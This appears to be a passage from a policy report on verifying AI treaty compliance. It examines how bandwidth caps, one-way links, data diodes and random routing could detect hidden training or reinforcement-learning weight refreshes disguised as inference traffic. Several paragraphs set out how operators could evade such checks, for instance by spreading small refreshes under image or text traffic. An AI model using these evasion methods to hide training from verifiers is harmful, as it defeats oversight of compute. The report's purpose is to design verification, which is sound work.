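A verifier can tell KV cache transfers from training traffic in several ways. The transfers go one way, from the chips that read prompts to the chips that write replies, while gradients go both ways. Each transfer is different because it belongs to one request, whereas a weight refresh sends the same data to every copy of the model. The transfers are also predictable. According to *ARK*, their destination, size and start time are all fixed once the chips have finished reading the prompt. An operator could log these details for each transfer, and the verifier could compare the log with the tap's record. The log alone wouldn't prove that the data was a KV cache, so the verifier would still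 need to rerun a sample.

A boundary that encloses both sets of chips avoids the problem. Drawing one gets easier as manufacturers connect more chips within one rack, although a larger rack can also hide a larger training run. New model designs may make it harder. *Prefill-as-a-Service* proposes sending KV caches between data centers, so that chips in one building read long prompts and chips in another write the replies. In its example, 32 chips read the longer half of the prompts for a hybrid model with a trillion weights and send an average of 13 Gb/s to the other site, or almost 6 TB an hour. The example is calculated from measured speeds, not measured on a running service.

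If operators adopt this arrangement, taps at the edge of the building will have to process much more traffic. The paper estimates that 10,000 chips reading long prompts for a hybrid model would send about 1.8 Tb/s out of the building, or about 46 Gb/s for every 256 chips. Cankaya calculated less than 1 Gb/s for replies. Commercial equipment can handle the higher speeds, so the tap would still work. But about 800 TB would leave the building every hour, enough to conceal many full copies of R1's weights.

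### Model loading and image traffic

When demand rises, an operator starts more copies of a model, and each new copy of an R1-sized model loads 1.34 TB. A node that loads one copy in an hour receives as much data as a rollout node that refreshes all its weights hourly. The same happens when an operator switches a node to another model.

Hashes resolve most of these cases, because an honest service usually reloads weights that the tap has already recorded. Volume alone doesn't show the difference, so a verifier that uses only a bandwidth limit has to allow for honest loading.

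The 48-hour loading schedule in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would suit a service with stable demand. But an operator whose customers are busiest in the afternoon could not start extra copies of the model at noon and shut them down at night, so it would have to keep them loaded and partly idle. Lucid Computing instead proposes a cap of 125 MB per second in each direction. Loading an R1-sized model would take three hours at that speed, which is slow but workable for a daily cycle.

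Physically separating storage traffic could also help. According to Cankaya, Nvidia's standard units give traffic between chips its own network with dedicated switches, but storage traffic sometimes shares switches with the network that carries prompts and replies. If weights could arrive only over a separate storage network, neither KV cache traffic nor customers' requests would hide a refresh. An operator with shared switches would have to rebuild part of its network first.

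Images and video cause a different problem because they are large and customers send them all day. Lucid Computing estimates the incoming traffic for its 72-chip rack as follows:

| Incoming requests | Rate | In one hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only, without labels | 1.8 MB/s | 6.5 GB |
| Text only, with labels and encryption | 5–6 MB/s | 18–22 GB |
| Mostly images | 30–60 MB/s | 108–216 GB |

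The estimates come from an AI research tool that the company used, and nobody has measured them on a real rack. Their scale is plausible, though, because image generation on a much smaller system produced bursts of about 700 kB per second in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test.

These figures matter most for small weight refreshes. A refresh of 13 GB once an hour is less than the text prompts that a busy node receives, and 80 GB an hour is less than the traffic of an image-heavy service. The operator could also spread a 13 GB refresh over the whole hour, at under 4 MB per second, leaving no burst to detect. Agents that operate software by looking at screenshots will probably make heavy incoming traffic more common, which would make small refreshes harder to detect.

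*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers reserving some groups of chips for text only and giving extra oversight to those that handle images. It also suggests letting models accept images and video but produce only text. That would keep the limit on outgoing traffic low, but it would leave the incoming link, over which weights arrive, without a tight limit.

### Letting data flow in only one direction

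Since gradients have to travel both ways, a verifier could hinder training by allowing heavy traffic in only one direction. Serving customers also requires some data in both directions, because prompts come in and replies go out. The one-way rule would therefore apply only to the fast link, and a narrow channel would carry text the other way.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests separate limits for incoming and outgoing data, adjusted to what each group of chips does. In its Llama 3.1 405B example, writing replies requires about 17 KB per second of outgoing data, a fifth of the incoming rate required for reading prompts. A group of chips that mainly writes long replies takes in little text, so it could work with a much lower incoming limit than one that reads documents.

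The effect depends on which direction the verifier restricts. Suppose the limit is 1 MB per second and the other direction is unrestricted:

| Workload | Limit on sending only | Limit on receiving only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining across several groups | Each exchange takes over 15 days | Each exchange takes over 15 days |
| Rollouts, full refresh | Hardly any effect | Each refresh takes over 15 days |
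| Rollouts, refresh 100 times smaller | Hardly any effect | Each refresh takes under four hours |
| Synthetic data generation | Hardly any effect | Hardly any effect |

A link that is fast inward and slow outward would let operators load models at full speed whenever they liked. It would stop gradient exchange just as well as a limit in both directions, but it would also let every weight refresh through. To restrain reinforcement learning, the verifier has to limit inbound traffic, which also makes it harder for honest operators to load models. None of these limits affects synthetic data generation, because its traffic resembles ordinary serving in both directions (see "Generating a trillion tokens of synthetic training data").

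Strict one-way links can already be built with data diodes, devices that physically allow data to pass in only one direction. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* uses diodes in a design for facilities that would protect trained models from the most capable governments. It says such facilities could be built now with proven technology, but recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because of their limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND's design is meant to keep a model's weights from being stolen, whereas a treaty verifier looking for reinforcement learning wants to keep new weights from arriving.

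Companies have their own reason to limit outgoing traffic, since it makes stealing weights harder. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic's security measures already include such limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that preventing training and preventing theft require different settings. A limit that added ten hours to every gradient exchange would make training impractically slow, but a limit that let a thief copy the whole model in ten hours would not protect the weights.

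A one-way rule also has to apply to each group of chips as a whole. If it only required each cable to be one-way, an operator could connect the groups in a ring, with each group sending data to the next, as many training systems already do to combine gradients. So the rule has to limit the total that a group sends across all its cables.

KV cache transfers make this harder. In an honest service, the groups that read prompts send heavily and the groups that write replies receive heavily. A rule could assign each group a fixed role. An operator trying to train under it could compute gradients in the sending groups and average them in the receiving groups, but could return the new weights quickly only through the route for loading models. If that route opened only once every 48 hours, the copies would make about 17,000 ten-second steps between updates, compared with 500 in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's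 low-communication run. Fixed roles would also hinder honest operators, because the scheduler in *Prefill-as-a-Service* switches machines between reading and writing as demand changes.

Lucid Computing proposes an arrangement that makes incoming data hard to aim. Every request would go through a router that picks a group at random, and groups could not contact one another directly. Replies would return to whoever sent the request, so collecting data from the groups would be easy, but delivering data to a particular group would take many attempts. If only a fraction $f$ of the groups can use a piece of data of size $s$, the delivery costs about

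$$\frac{s}{f}$$

in incoming traffic. Lucid Computing uses this to estimate that pretraining a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as long. For that model, $f$ would be between 1/36 and 1/16, because each group could hold only a small part of it.

For a weight refresh, however, $f$ is about 1. Every rollout group needs the same weights, so it hardly matters which group a piece reaches first, as long as the operator sends the pieces with enough redundancy for each group to rebuild the whole. The router would therefore add almost no delay. The operator would still need hidden software in each group to extract weights from what look like ordinary prompts, and inspections might prevent that. Lucid Computing, which hasn't built the system yet, says the design isn't meant to stop reinforcement learning within a single group.

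Random routing would also add a lot of computing for agents. Most of an agent's requests repeat a long conversation with a little added at the end, and operators avoid reprocessing it by sending each request to chips that already hold its KV cache. If the router picks a group of chips at random, they usually have to process the whole conversation again. Lucid Computing includes this reprocessing in its traffic estimates but has not measured how much it would slow a service.

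Lucid Computing estimates that a busy text service needs at least 1.8 MB of incoming data per second, not counting any labels. At that speed, a 13 GB refresh would take about two hours. A limit on incoming data that allowed ordinary text prompts would therefore permit around a dozen refreshes of that size a day on a node reserved for rollouts, and one that allowed images would permit hundreds.
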